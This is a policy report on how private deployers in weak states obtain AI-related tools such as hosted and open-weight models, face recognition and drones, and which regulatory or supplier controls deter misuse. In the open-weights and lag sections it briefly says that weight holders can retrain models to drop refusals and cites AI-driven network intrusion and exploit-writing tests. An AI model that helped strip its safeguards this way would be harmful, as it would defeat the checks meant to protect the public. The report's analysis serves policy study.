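# Private use of capable AI in countries with weak regulators and courts: which controls work

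## Weak states, private users and the controls available

Security firms, moneylenders, military contractors, militias and lone criminals now use tools that a decade ago belonged mostly to well-funded police forces and intelligence services. These tools include cameras that pick a face out of a crowd, software that copies a phone's contents from another continent, and drones that follow a moving vehicle without a pilot steering. Each relies partly on artificial intelligence (AI), though often less than sellers claim. Users buy them from makers and resellers, rent them online or download them free.

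A private deployer is a non-state person or organisation that uses an AI system, lawfully or not. Many private deployers work in countries where inspections are rare and a lawsuit can last longer than the business it concerns. Even there, the maker of a tool may be able to switch it off from abroad, the maker's government may forbid the sale, and a development lender may refuse to fund the project. A lever is any means by which someone can change what a private deployer does with a capability.

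### State capacity and how to measure it

State capacity is a state's practical ability to make rules, detect breaches and enforce decisions across its territory. A state can have one of these abilities without the others. A parliament can pass a data protection act in a few weeks by borrowing much of Europe's, but finding out which shops photograph their customers requires inspectors, vehicles and someone who can read a server log. Shutting the cameras down requires an order that the police are willing to carry out.

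Capacity also varies between agencies. Kenya's Supreme Court annulled a presidential election in 2017, which few courts anywhere have done, but the country's data protection authority dates only from 2020 and has a small staff to oversee every lender, school and hospital that keeps records on people. In Haiti, capacity varies more by place. Gangs have held most of the capital, Port-au-Prince, for several years, so a ministry's decision can bind people in one district and have no effect a few streets away.

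The best-known measures of governance are the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which combine 35 surveys and expert assessments into six scores for more than 200 economies. Three of the six bear on private deployers. The World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines "government effectiveness" as covering the quality of public services, the civil service and policy implementation; "regulatory quality" as covering the ability to make regulations that promote private business; and "rule of law" as covering contracts, property, police, courts and crime. Each score treats its sources as noisy measures of the same underlying quantity and gives more weight to those that agree with the others. All the sources record perceptions. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, defend that choice because people act on what they expect, so a citizen who doubts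 that the police will come does not call them. They also recommend reading the scores alongside administrative records and audits.

The World Bank's governance scores run from roughly −2.5 to +2.5, with Singapore first on government effectiveness at 2.26. The statistics site HistorySaid republishes them on its country pages (*Haiti*, *South Africa*, *Kenya Regulatory Quality 2020s*, *Kenya vs West Bank and Gaza* and *Haiti Regulatory Quality 2020s*). It labels the latest figures 2025, though they most likely describe 2024, the last year in the World Bank's revised series. On government effectiveness, Kenya scores −0.22, South Africa −0.42 and Haiti −2.34. On regulatory quality, Kenya scores −0.40, South Africa −0.36 and Haiti −1.41. South Africa does much better on rule of law, at +0.29 against Kenya's −0.21, which fits the common view that its judges are stronger than its administration.

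The World Bank publishes a margin of error with each of these scores and advises readers to disregard a difference between two countries whose margins overlap, as they did for about 40 percent of country pairs in 2024. Kenya's lead of 0.2 over South Africa on effectiveness is probably too small to count, but Haiti's gap from both is large enough. A more serious problem is that "regulatory quality" rewards rules that suit private business, so a government could score well on it without knowing what local firms do with their cameras.

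The Rule of Law Index, which the non-profit World Justice Project compiles from household and expert surveys, is more relevant here because it scores regulatory enforcement separately. The World Justice Project's *Kenya Ranks 102 out of 143* (2025) places Kenya 82nd on civil justice, 99th on regulatory enforcement and 137th on absence of corruption. A firm in Nairobi therefore faces middling civil courts and officials whom respondents rate among the most corrupt in the index. Prime Business Africa's *Rwanda Leads Sub-Saharan Africa in Rule of Law Rankings* (2026) reports that South Africa scored 0.56 out of 1 in the same edition, sixth in sub-Saharan Africa. The World Justice Project (2025) ranked Haiti 140th of 143. A year earlier, its *Haiti Ranks 139 out of 142* (2024) placed Haiti 140th of 142 on regulatory enforcement.

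A high rank for rule of law does not guarantee good government, because a state can be good at enforcing rules that its critics think bad. Africa Presse's *État de droit en Afrique* (2026) reports that Rwanda again leads the continent in the 2026 ranking, published on 21 October, at 40th in the world, while civil liberties groups continue to criticise it sharply. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *2026 Ibrahim Index of African Governance* (2026) reports that rule of law and justice were worse in 2025 than in 2016 for more than 80 percent of the continent's people. The impartiality of judges fell furthest, and law enforcement was the only component that improved.

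Indices of this kind omit much of what determines whether courts matter to a private deployer, including whether anyone brings a case. In an Afrobarometer survey reproduced in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), half of Kenyans said they trusted the courts, down from 61 percent in 2011. Only 3 percent said they would take a legal problem to a formal court, compared with 29 percent who would go to the police and 21 percent who would go to elders. Fewer than half thought they could afford to take a case to court.

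The indices measure detection less well than any other part of capacity, and a regulator's staff and budget are a better guide to it. An authority with ten inspectors who each complete two site visits a month would make 240 visits a year. If 10,000 businesses in the country run face recognition, the average business can expect a visit about once in 42 years, however strict the law is. Budgets differ widely even among rich governments. *Global AI Governance*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, compares the 46.5 million euros planned for the European Union's AI Office with the 116 million that Britain had earmarked for its AI Safety Institute.

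The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank based in South Africa, had researchers in 135 countries look for AI policies and evidence that they were being applied. *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (African Wireless Communications, 2026) reports the results. The researchers found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases with an active policy worldwide and 45 percent in the Global South. Only 21 percent of the 170 cases documented in Africa had legal force, and the rest were mostly strategies, guidance and drafts. Kenya scored 39.53 out of 100, the third-highest score in Africa. South Africa, despite its strong courts, is not among the six African countries that scored above the global average of about 35.

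### What the technologies do

Face recognition relies on AI. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, finds the face in an image, and a second one turns it into a list of several hundred numbers, arranged so that two pictures of one person give similar lists. The software then uses arithmetic to measure how far apart two lists are, and reports a match when the distance is below a threshold that the operator sets. Checking a traveller against a passport photograph takes one comparison, but searching a crowd against a watchlist takes millions, so it produces many more errors. With 50,000 passers-by a day, a watchlist of 10,000 people and one false match in every 100,000 comparisons, there would be about 5,000 false alarms daily. Iris recognition needs much less AI. In the method that John Daugman of Cambridge University devised in the early 1990s, an infrared camera photographs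 the eye and a fixed mathematical filter turns the iris pattern into a code of 2,048 ones and zeros. Codes from two different eyes disagree on about half their digits, so the software treats two codes as the same eye if they disagree on fewer than about a third. Newer systems often add a neural network to find the edges of the iris, and some use one to produce the code.

Phone spyware contains little or no AI. The operator uses a flaw in the phone's software, or tricks the owner into opening a link, to install a hidden program. That program reads messages after the phone has decrypted them, copies photographs, tracks location and can turn on the microphone. Cheaper products, which abusers often buy to watch a partner, usually require someone to hold the unlocked phone for a few minutes. Current AI models can find software flaws and write code that exploits them, which used to be the scarce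 and expensive part of an attack. They can also transcribe, translate and search what the program collects. The spyware trade belongs in a study of AI controls mainly because governments, courts and technology companies have tried nearly every kind of control on it.

Cheap drones can fly without AI. Motion sensors and control formulas that predate machine learning keep them level, and satellite positioning guides them along a route. In most armed use, a person steers by watching live video. Some drones also use a neural network to recognise objects in that video, which lets a consumer drone follow a cyclist or avoid a tree. Armed users want the same function for the last few hundred metres of an attack. The pilot marks a target and the software keeps it in the centre of the picture, so the drone can finish its flight even if jamming cuts the radio link. Far fewer cheap drones carry software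 that also picks the target.

### Hosted models and open weights

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a developer adjusts in training until the model does its task well. What an outsider can control depends largely on where that file is stored.

A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and the user reaches it over the internet. Every request passes through the supplier, who can ask for identity documents, exclude whole countries, examine suspicious activity and close the account. These measures are called model access controls. They also include staged release, in which a supplier gives a new model to a few vetted users before releasing it to the public.

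A user who downloads a model's open weights can run it without the supplier, who then can't see the requests or cut off access. Developers train many models to decline dangerous requests, but a user who holds the weights can retrain the model to comply, often at modest cost. The licence may forbid all this, but enforcing it would mean finding the user and suing. The remaining constraint is hardware. Small models run on a laptop, while the largest need several data-centre chips, which most small users have to rent. Whoever rents out the chips can then do some of the policing that the developer cannot. A similar choice exists in face recognition, where a shop can pay a cloud service for each search or install free software on its own computer.

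### Who the private deployers are

Private deployers differ in what they stand to lose, and that largely decides which pressures work on them.

A licensed firm, such as a security company with a government permit or a registered lender, has premises, staff, a bank account and clients who may be embarrassed by a scandal. Fines, court orders and the threat of losing its permit therefore affect how it behaves. An unlicensed firm may do the same business from a rented flat or a foreign address. It has no permit to lose and leaves fines unpaid. But it needs customers to find it and a way to receive payment, so an app store or a payment company can hurt it more than a government ministry can.

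Government contractors are hard to police because the authority that should police them is often their client. A foreign company that flies drones for an embattled government has little to fear from that government's inspectors, but its home country has its own prosecutors, company register and export rules.

Armed groups operate outside the licensing system and ignore summonses. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) count more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in Africa in 2017, and they expect advanced AI to make such wars more destructive where state institutions are weak. Militias depend on suppliers for aircraft, batteries and internet connections. A lone criminal may need only a laptop and a few accounts under false names. Closing those accounts slows the criminal down until an arrest can be made, which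 requires someone to identify the person and a police force prepared to act.

The categories overlap. A militia leader can own a licensed security company, and a registered lender can run an unregistered app on the side.

### The levers and who holds them

The table follows the path of a capability from its maker to its user.

| Lever | Who holds it | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model access controls | Supplier of the AI model | Check identity, exclude countries, ban accounts, stage a release |
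| Controls built into a product | Maker of the drone, terminal or software | Restrict where it works, disable it remotely |
| Vendor terms | Supplier, or a platform whose terms a spyware company breaks | End the service, sue |
| Export licences, sanctions and prosecutions | Government of the supplier's or contractor's home country | Forbid a sale, freeze assets, bring charges |
| Local permits and inspection | Local government, including its data protection authority | Grant or withdraw a permit, inspect, fine |
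| Court orders | Local courts | Halt a project, order the deletion of data, award damages |
| App store rules | Apple, Google and other store owners | Demand proof of a licence, remove an app |
| Donor conditions | Aid agencies, development banks and investors | Withhold money, require safeguards |

Vendor terms are the conditions a supplier writes into a sale, subscription or licence, including its right to end service. An export licence is permission from the supplier's government to sell a controlled good or service abroad. Donor conditions are requirements attached to aid, development loans or development investment. A cut-off is a supplier's withdrawal of a product or service from a user, and substitution is the user's switch to another supplier or tool afterwards. The effectiveness of nearly every supplier-side control depends mainly on how hard substitution is. These controls also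 weaken when an intermediary, meaning a broker or reseller, stands between maker and user, since the maker may not know who the user is.

Those who hold these controls have their own interests. A supplier that bans a customer loses revenue, and its customers may include the local government. Funders are less directly involved in the sale, and some already tie their decisions to the governance scores described above. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government aid agency, grades countries against others of similar income on a scorecard that uses World Bank data. On data to 2023, Kenya passed the government effectiveness test at the 94th percentile, and Haiti, on its own scorecard, failed at the 4th.

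How much a weak state can do alone is disputed. Hacker and colleagues argue that countries that use AI but do not build the leading models can still regulate their local users. Those users are within reach of local law and mostly too small to outspend a regulator, and competitors who obey the rules have a reason to report those who do not. Hacker and colleagues add the condition that the state must invest in expert regulators and in courts that can handle complex cases quickly. Their argument is a good one for licensed firms in a crowded market. It applies much less to Port-au-Prince, where the deployer may be a gang with no permit to lose and no law-abiding competitor to report it.

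## How the capabilities reach small private users

A private deployer with little money can pay for a hosted model, download open weights, rent cameras or identity checks by the month, alter a consumer device, or buy from a reseller. One with more money can hire a foreign contractor who supplies both the tool and the person to run it. Every option except the contractor can cost no more than a used car. The options differ more in how much skill the user needs and how much the supplier can see or switch off after the sale.

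### Hosted models

The large AI companies offer free versions of their chatbots, and OpenAI has charged $20 a month for ChatGPT's standard paid plan in the United States since 2023. That is $240 a year, roughly a tenth of Kenya's annual income per head, so the price keeps people out. In 2025 OpenAI began selling a smaller plan in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5.

A firm that builds a model into its own software pays by the token, a fragment of a word, and even heavy use can be cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the cost of one long attempt to break into a simulated company network, using up to 100 million tokens, at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Anthropic released those models in the winter of 2025–26.

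Using a chatbot takes little more than the ability to write a clear request. Connecting one to a customer database used to require a programmer, but the models now write much of the code.

The supplier receives the user's requests, internet address and payment details, and it can close one account or withdraw a model from everyone. But it often can't tell what a request is for, because an honest lender and a fraudster may ask for the same polite message demanding payment. Accounts also don't always correspond to people. Five employees may share one login, and a banned user may come back with a cousin's documents. Some business customers negotiate terms under which the supplier keeps no record of their requests, which leaves little to examine if a complaint arrives later.

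### Downloaded models

Open-weight models are free to download, so the expense is the computer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Free programs install a small model and open a chat window in a few minutes, so running one takes little more skill than using a hosted chatbot.

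The largest models need much more hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 as a model with downloadable weights, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, which makes it somewhat less accurate, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes of memory. A top gaming card holds 32 gigabytes, so the user would need 44 of them, or about ten of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips. Renting ten H200s would cost $720 a day at an assumed $3 an hour each, and the user would also need someone who knows how to make the chips work together.

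Most small users of large open models therefore pay a hosting company by the token. AISI estimated that, at the developers' list prices, the 100-million-token run that cost $85 on Claude would cost $46 on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, both Chinese models. A hosting company can ban a customer just as Anthropic can, but several companies may host the same open model, so the customer can switch to another and keep using it.

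A developer permanently loses control of a model when it releases the weights, as AISI points out, so if weaknesses in the safeguards are found later, it can't fix them in copies already downloaded. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that users who run an open model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

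### How far downloadable models trail the frontier

A fair estimate for late 2026 is that the best downloadable models are four to eight months behind the best models on public sale, though estimates vary with the test. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), an update for Epoch, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap in scores was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

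Government testers have tended to find longer lags. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The agency also found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier.

Hacking is the capability that matters most to lone criminals. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. It is too early to say whether the gap is closing steadily. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Kimi K3 gives some reason for doubt. Counterpoint Research described it as close to the top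 closed models on general benchmarks, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

Benchmark scores probably overstate the abilities of open models somewhat, since developers can tune a model to well-known tests. Epoch AI warns of this for small models that can run on a gaming graphics card. The comparisons also leave out the stronger models that leading companies don't let outsiders test.

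How much the lag matters depends on the deployer. A moneylender who wants software to sort applications can manage with last year's model. A few months matter more to a criminal who attacks computers, because he has to act before their flaws are fixed. Even so, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Longer operations are harder. On AISI's simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then stalled. The network had no defenders watching it, so a real one would probably be harder to break through.

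### Rented cameras and identity checks

A shop or security firm can rent face recognition from a company such as Amazon, which charges about a dollar for every thousand images searched against a stored list of faces. A shop that searches one image for each of 1,000 daily visitors would pay about $30 a month. Searching one image of each of the 50,000 daily passers-by in the earlier example of false alarms would cost about $1,500 a month, and searching several images of each person would cost several times that. In Johannesburg, security companies rent live feeds from street cameras that another firm owns.

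Lenders and payment companies rent identity checks in much the same way. The customer photographs an identity card and then her face, and the service reports whether they match. Prices run from a few cents to a couple of dollars per check. The payment company Stripe charges $1.50 in the United States.

These services take little technical skill to use, but somebody has to judge where to set the threshold for a match and what a guard should do when the system reports one. A firm that keeps the supplier's threshold and treats every match as proof will stop a lot of innocent people.

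The supplier of a hosted face recognition service can see the images and the volume of searches, and it can end the service at once. It usually can't see why a face is on a watchlist or what happened to the person afterwards. Its rules may also not cover private users. In 2020 Amazon stopped letting police forces use its face comparison service in criminal investigations, but the ban never covered private security companies doing similar work in countries with few police.

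When a provider cuts off a client, the client keeps any photographs and names it has already saved. It can also replace the service fairly easily, because free face recognition software runs on an ordinary computer. The developers of InsightFace, a popular package, restrict its pretrained models to non-commercial research, but they have no way of knowing when a shop ignores that condition.

### Consumer devices that users modify

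DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, sells folding camera drones for about $300 to a little over $2,000. Soldiers in Ukraine have flown simpler racing-style drones, which workshops assemble from separate parts for around $500 each. Free autopilot software such as ArduPilot can steer a home-built aircraft along a route.

The skill needed depends on the drone. A camera drone holds itself steady, and most people can fly one after an afternoon's practice. A racing-style drone takes weeks to master, and building one takes some knowledge of electronics. Arming either kind requires experience with explosives, which many militias have and most hobbyists lack. Running the final approach without a pilot also requires the right software, a small onboard computer and someone to make them work with the aircraft.

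The maker's control weakens as the user modifies the device. A new DJI drone must be activated through a phone app, which gives the company a record of the account and sometimes of flights. The company can also restrict the drone through software updates. An owner who keeps the drone offline stops receiving the updates, and one who replaces the control board removes the maker's software. Satellite internet terminals, which armed groups also use, are an exception among consumer devices because they do not work without a live subscription.

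### Resellers

Resellers serve buyers whom the maker won't deal with directly, who have no foreign bank card, or who prefer to pay in cash. They charge the maker's price plus a margin, and often install the equipment and train the buyer's staff, so the buyer may need less skill than if they bought directly. Spyware makers sell through resellers, and some people buy access to hosted models in bulk and resell it under another name.

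A maker that sells through resellers relies on them to identify the end users. Suppose that a camera company sells 500 units to a distributor, which sells 50 of them to a dealer in another country. If one unit turns up in a militia's compound, the company can trace its serial number to the distributor but must ask the distributor who bought it. If the distributor names the dealer, the company can block that one unit, provided it built in a way to do so. If the distributor refuses, the company can either stop supplying it, which also hurts the buyers of the other 499 cameras, or do nothing. Each additional intermediary makes it more likely that the company will do nothing, though a reseller with a registered office and a supply contract also has something to lose by refusing to cooperate.

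### Foreign contractors

A client who hires a contractor needs no technical skill, because the contractor supplies the drones or software and the people who operate them. This is the most expensive route. Six operators at an assumed $10,000 a month each would cost $720,000 a year, excluding aircraft and insurance. The clients are therefore mostly governments, mining companies and wealthy individuals. In Haiti, a foreign contractor has flown armed drones against gangs for the government.

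The drone maker deals with a contractor and may not know which country its drones are flying in. But a cut-off hurts the client more on this route than on most others. If the crew leaves without training local staff, the client may be left with equipment that nobody can use.

### AI use by country and income

Nobody counts the security firms that use face search or the militias that fly modified drones. The available figures cover chatbots and similar generative AI tools, so they describe the first supply route fairly well but contain hardly any information about the others.

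Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) covers the most economies, 147. It estimates that 17.8 percent of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The share was 27.5 percent in the Global North and 15.4 percent in the Global South. It was 23.1 percent in South Africa, 10.1 in Nigeria, 8.7 in Kenya and 8.5 in Haiti. For the second quarter, the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports Microsoft's figures as 18.8 percent worldwide, 28.8 percent in the North and 16.2 percent in the South.

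AI use rises with income. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between countries' AI use and their income per head, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* adds that the gap in use widens sharply below $20,000 of income per head. State capacity seems to matter much less. Haiti's government is far weaker than Kenya's on every measure in the previous section, yet the estimated share of people using AI is almost the same in both countries.

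These are estimates, and the method is weakest in poor countries. Misra and colleagues used the usage data that some Windows computers send to Microsoft to measure the share of users who visited sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They multiplied that share by an estimate of how many people have a computer or tablet, then scaled the result up for phones using each country's general ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic.

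If 30 percent of a country's Windows users use AI and the adjustment for access to computers is 0.15, then 4.5 percent of working-age people use AI on a computer. If phones carry 1.5 times as much traffic as computers, the method adds 6.75 percentage points for phones and subtracts a small overlap, for a total of about 11 percent. If phones carry four times as much, the total is nearly 22 percent. Where few people own a computer, the estimate therefore depends mostly on the ratio of phone to computer traffic. The method also assumes that people divide their AI use between devices as they divide the rest of their browsing, which Misra and colleagues concede is difficult to validate.

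Microsoft pooled neighbouring countries where it had too little data, so some of its national figures are regional. Nigeria has the same figure as 11 other West African countries, including Ghana and Niger. Ethiopia, Somalia and Sudan share another figure with five of their neighbours. Haiti's figure matches no neighbour's, so it is probably the country's own, and it implies around 600,000 users.

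*Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that 97.5 percent of Kenyan adults who are online told a survey they had used an AI tool in the past month, the highest rate in the world. Much of the difference from Microsoft's 8.7 percent arises because the survey counts only people who are online. But even if only a third of Kenyan adults were online, the survey would imply that about 32 percent of all adults use AI, nearly four times Microsoft's figure. People who answer online surveys are probably keener on technology than their neighbours, and Microsoft probably misses a lot of phone use, so the true share of all adults is probably between these two estimates.

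Misra and colleagues also found high rates of AI use among people with internet access. In Zambia, 12 percent of the working-age population used AI, but 34 percent of those online did. In the 15 countries with the lowest internet access, among those with separate estimates, an average of 23 percent of people online used AI, compared with 20 percent elsewhere. This suggests that lack of access limits use more than lack of interest does, and access can change quickly. Abungu and colleagues note that internet use in Myanmar rose from under 1 percent of the population in 2011 to roughly 44 percent in 2020.

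OpenAI's September 2025 study of ChatGPT reported that, by May 2025, use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. The study covers only consumer accounts, so it leaves out business customers, and a login shared by a whole office appears as one user. Anthropic's Economic Index, from the same month, reported that Nigeria's share of Claude use was about a fifth of its share of the world's working-age population, while Singapore's was more than four times its population share. Each company has data only on its own customers, so neither source covers people who switched to a rival.

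Evidence on small firms is even thinner. The best-known business survey, by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 78 percent of organisations used AI in at least one part of their work in 2024, but it was not designed to represent firms such as a twelve-person lender in Lagos.

Counts of website visits and accounts miss anyone who runs a downloaded model offline, and one computer in an internet café may represent dozens of people. These gaps matter little for estimating how many students use chatbots but a good deal for tracking private deployers, because someone who wants to avoid a supplier's attention has good reason to choose a route that leaves no trace in the data.

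### What the supplier keeps after the sale

Prices in the table are approximate, and those for chips and contractors rest on the assumptions above.

| Route | What the user pays | Skill needed | What the supplier still sees | What the supplier can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Nothing to $20 a month; more for heavy use | A clear request; some programming to build it into other software | Requests, account, payment and connection details | The whole service, at once |
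| Downloaded open weights | Nothing for the file; under $2,500 for a card that runs a small model; about $700 a day in rented chips for the largest | Little for a small model; a systems engineer for a large one | Nothing, though a hosting company sees its own customers | Nothing, though a hosting company can end its service |
| Rented cameras and identity checks | About $1 per 1,000 face searches; cents to $2 per identity check | Basic computer use; judgement about matches | Images, search volume and the client's account | The service, but not data the client has saved |
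| Modified consumer device | $300 to just over $2,000 for a drone | From an afternoon's practice to weeks of training, plus electronics | Activation, and whatever the device sends when online | Little once the owner keeps it offline or replaces its software |
| Purchase through a reseller | The maker's price plus a margin | Often less, since the reseller installs and trains | The reseller, rarely the user | Supply to the reseller; sometimes a single unit, if the maker can trace it |
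| Foreign contractor | Hundreds of thousands of dollars a year or more | None for the client | The contractor, not always the client or country | Parts, updates and support for the contractor, who can also withdraw the crew |

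## What has to happen for a rule to bite

A regulator's fine or a supplier's cut-off changes what a private deployer does only if the deployer expects to lose more by breaking the rule than by following it. That usually requires several people to do their jobs in sequence, and in a weak state any of them may fail to.

### The deterrence condition

A person breaks the law when the offence promises more than he could get by using his time and money in other ways, as Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968 and began the modern economics of law enforcement. For a rule that carries a fine, this means that a user complies when

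p × F > gain from breaking the rule

where p is the chance of a penalty and F is its size. Suppose the fine is 1,000,000 and one offender in ten pays it. Breaking the rule then costs 100,000 on average. A firm that would save 60,000 by ignoring the rule should obey it, and a firm that would save 200,000 should not.

The condition is rough. It assumes the user is indifferent to risk, but a cautious owner may comply to avoid even a small chance of ruin. The user also acts on their own estimate of p, which may be much too high in the month after a well-publicised raid. Many firms also obey unenforced rules, out of conscience or because their clients insist.

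Raising a fine above what a company can pay adds no deterrence. If a company has only 300,000 in the bank, a fine of 50,000,000 deters it no more than one of 5,000,000. Heavy fines still tempt governments with few inspectors, because the expected fine is the chance of paying it times its size. Doubling the fine should therefore deter as much as doubling the chance of paying it, and it costs the government nothing. Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of conviction affects crime more than the severity of the punishment does, though he found that none of the prominent theories of crime explained why.

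### From breach to payment

The chance of a penalty is the product of four chances. Someone has to see the breach, an authority has to open a case, a regulator or court has to decide it against the user, and the state has to collect the money. Each chance is conditional on the previous step.

Take a security firm that keeps an illegal database of faces. Purely for illustration, suppose that the chance that anyone sees the breach is 0.3, the chance that the authority then opens a case is 0.2, the chance of a decision against the firm is 0.5, and the chance that the state collects is 0.5:

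0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.015

A fine of 5,000,000 then costs the firm 75,000 in expectation. If the database is worth 200,000 to the firm, it will keep the database. If the authority opened a case on 60 percent of the breaches it heard about instead of 20 percent, the expected fine would be 225,000, and the firm would do better to delete the faces. Perfect detection, with cases still opened on only 20 percent of breaches and the other steps unchanged, would give an expected fine of 250,000, which is only slightly higher.

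Even 0.3 is too high an estimate if detection depends on inspectors. In the earlier example of ten inspectors and 10,000 businesses, a firm's annual chance of a visit was 0.024. Using that figure instead of 0.3 reduces the expected fine to 6,000. Most detection therefore has to come from complaints, leaks and journalists.

Delay reduces the expected penalty further. If the firm pays five years after the breach and can earn 15 percent a year on the money until then, the fine costs it about half as much, or roughly 37,000 in expectation. Cases over cameras in South Africa and iris scans in Kenya, which a later section covers, have moved slowly enough for this to matter.

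Bribery does more damage. Once a case is open, the firm in the example expects to lose 1,250,000, because two steps remain, each with a probability of 0.5. If an official offers to lose the file for 200,000, both are better off. A firm that can count on such an offer when it decides whether to break the rule faces an expected cost of only 12,000, and a larger fine mostly raises the bribe the official can demand.

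A rule is also harder to enforce when nearly everyone breaks it. Becker measured p, the probability of conviction, as convictions divided by offences, so it falls as offences rise if the number of convictions stays fixed. An authority that can finish 20 cases a year punishes one offender in five if there are 100, and one in 500 if there are 10,000. With so few staff, the authority would do better to announce that it will pursue the hundred largest lenders this year than to threaten everybody.

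### When a supplier ends the service

A similar calculation works for a cut-off. The formula below is a simplification introduced here, and economists have not established it as a result:

expected loss = (chance seen) × (chance the supplier acts) × (share of value with no replacement) × value

The value is what the tool is worth to the user over the period in question. For illustration, let the supplier of a hosted service see a breach with a chance of 0.9 and act on it with a chance of 0.5. Let the user be able to replace 80 percent of what the tool does, and let the tool be worth 5,000,000:

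0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 5,000,000 = 450,000

That expected loss is six times the expected fine. The supplier receives the requests, so it has a better chance of noticing a breach, and it can act without a court or bailiff. But if a perfect substitute exists, the share with no replacement is zero, so the expected loss is also zero, however closely the supplier monitors use.

The result depends heavily on how the user got the tool. A shop that rents face search and has saved its own photographs might lose only 2 percent of the value by moving to free software, which cuts the loss from 450,000 to 45,000. A client whose foreign drone crew goes home might lose 80 percent, or 1,800,000. If the tool came through a reseller who names the final user only one time in five, any of these figures falls by four-fifths. If the user downloaded the weights, the supplier sees nothing and the loss is zero.

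The share also depends on rival suppliers. It stays low if they accept anyone the original supplier bans, and rises if they exchange the names of banned clients. The supplier's commercial interests affect the chance that it acts, since a supplier is slower to ban a client who pays half a million dollars a year than one who pays twenty dollars a month.

Punishing honest customers by mistake weakens deterrence. Suppose a ban costs a customer 1,000,000, and the supplier bans 45 percent of customers who break the rules and 5 percent of those who don't. Breaking the rules then raises a customer's chance of a ban by 40 percentage points, so the expected cost of a breach is 400,000, not 450,000. Officials who fine honest firms to extract bribes weaken deterrence in the same way.

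A cut-off can also be useful even when it deters nobody. A militia that ignores every summons still cannot use a satellite terminal after the company disables it.

### Honest audits in Gujarat

A regulator can improve some of these chances without hiring many more inspectors. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, whose pollution board oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measure emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the board. The board could strike off an auditor for false reports, and a plant that filed no report risked closure. But the plant chose the auditor and paid for the audit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile works, the most common kind of plant in the scheme, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors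 were probably not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed audit scheme for two years. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate averaging 45,000 rupees (about $900). Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the least accurate quarter of auditors receiving 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half receiving 52,500.

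At the plants still under the old scheme, auditors reported that 7 percent exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit, and the reform cut that share by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both schemes at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

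The deterrence condition depends most on the share of readings above the limit that revealed a breach. By a rough calculation from the published figures, that share was at most 35 percent under the old scheme and 86 percent under the new. The same proportional improvement would raise the chance of detection in the worked example from 0.3 to about 0.74, and the expected fine from 75,000 to about 185,000.

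Average pollution from the plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants). Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is because plants cleaned up where the board was likely to penalize them. The board threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, and in more than 70 percent of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit.

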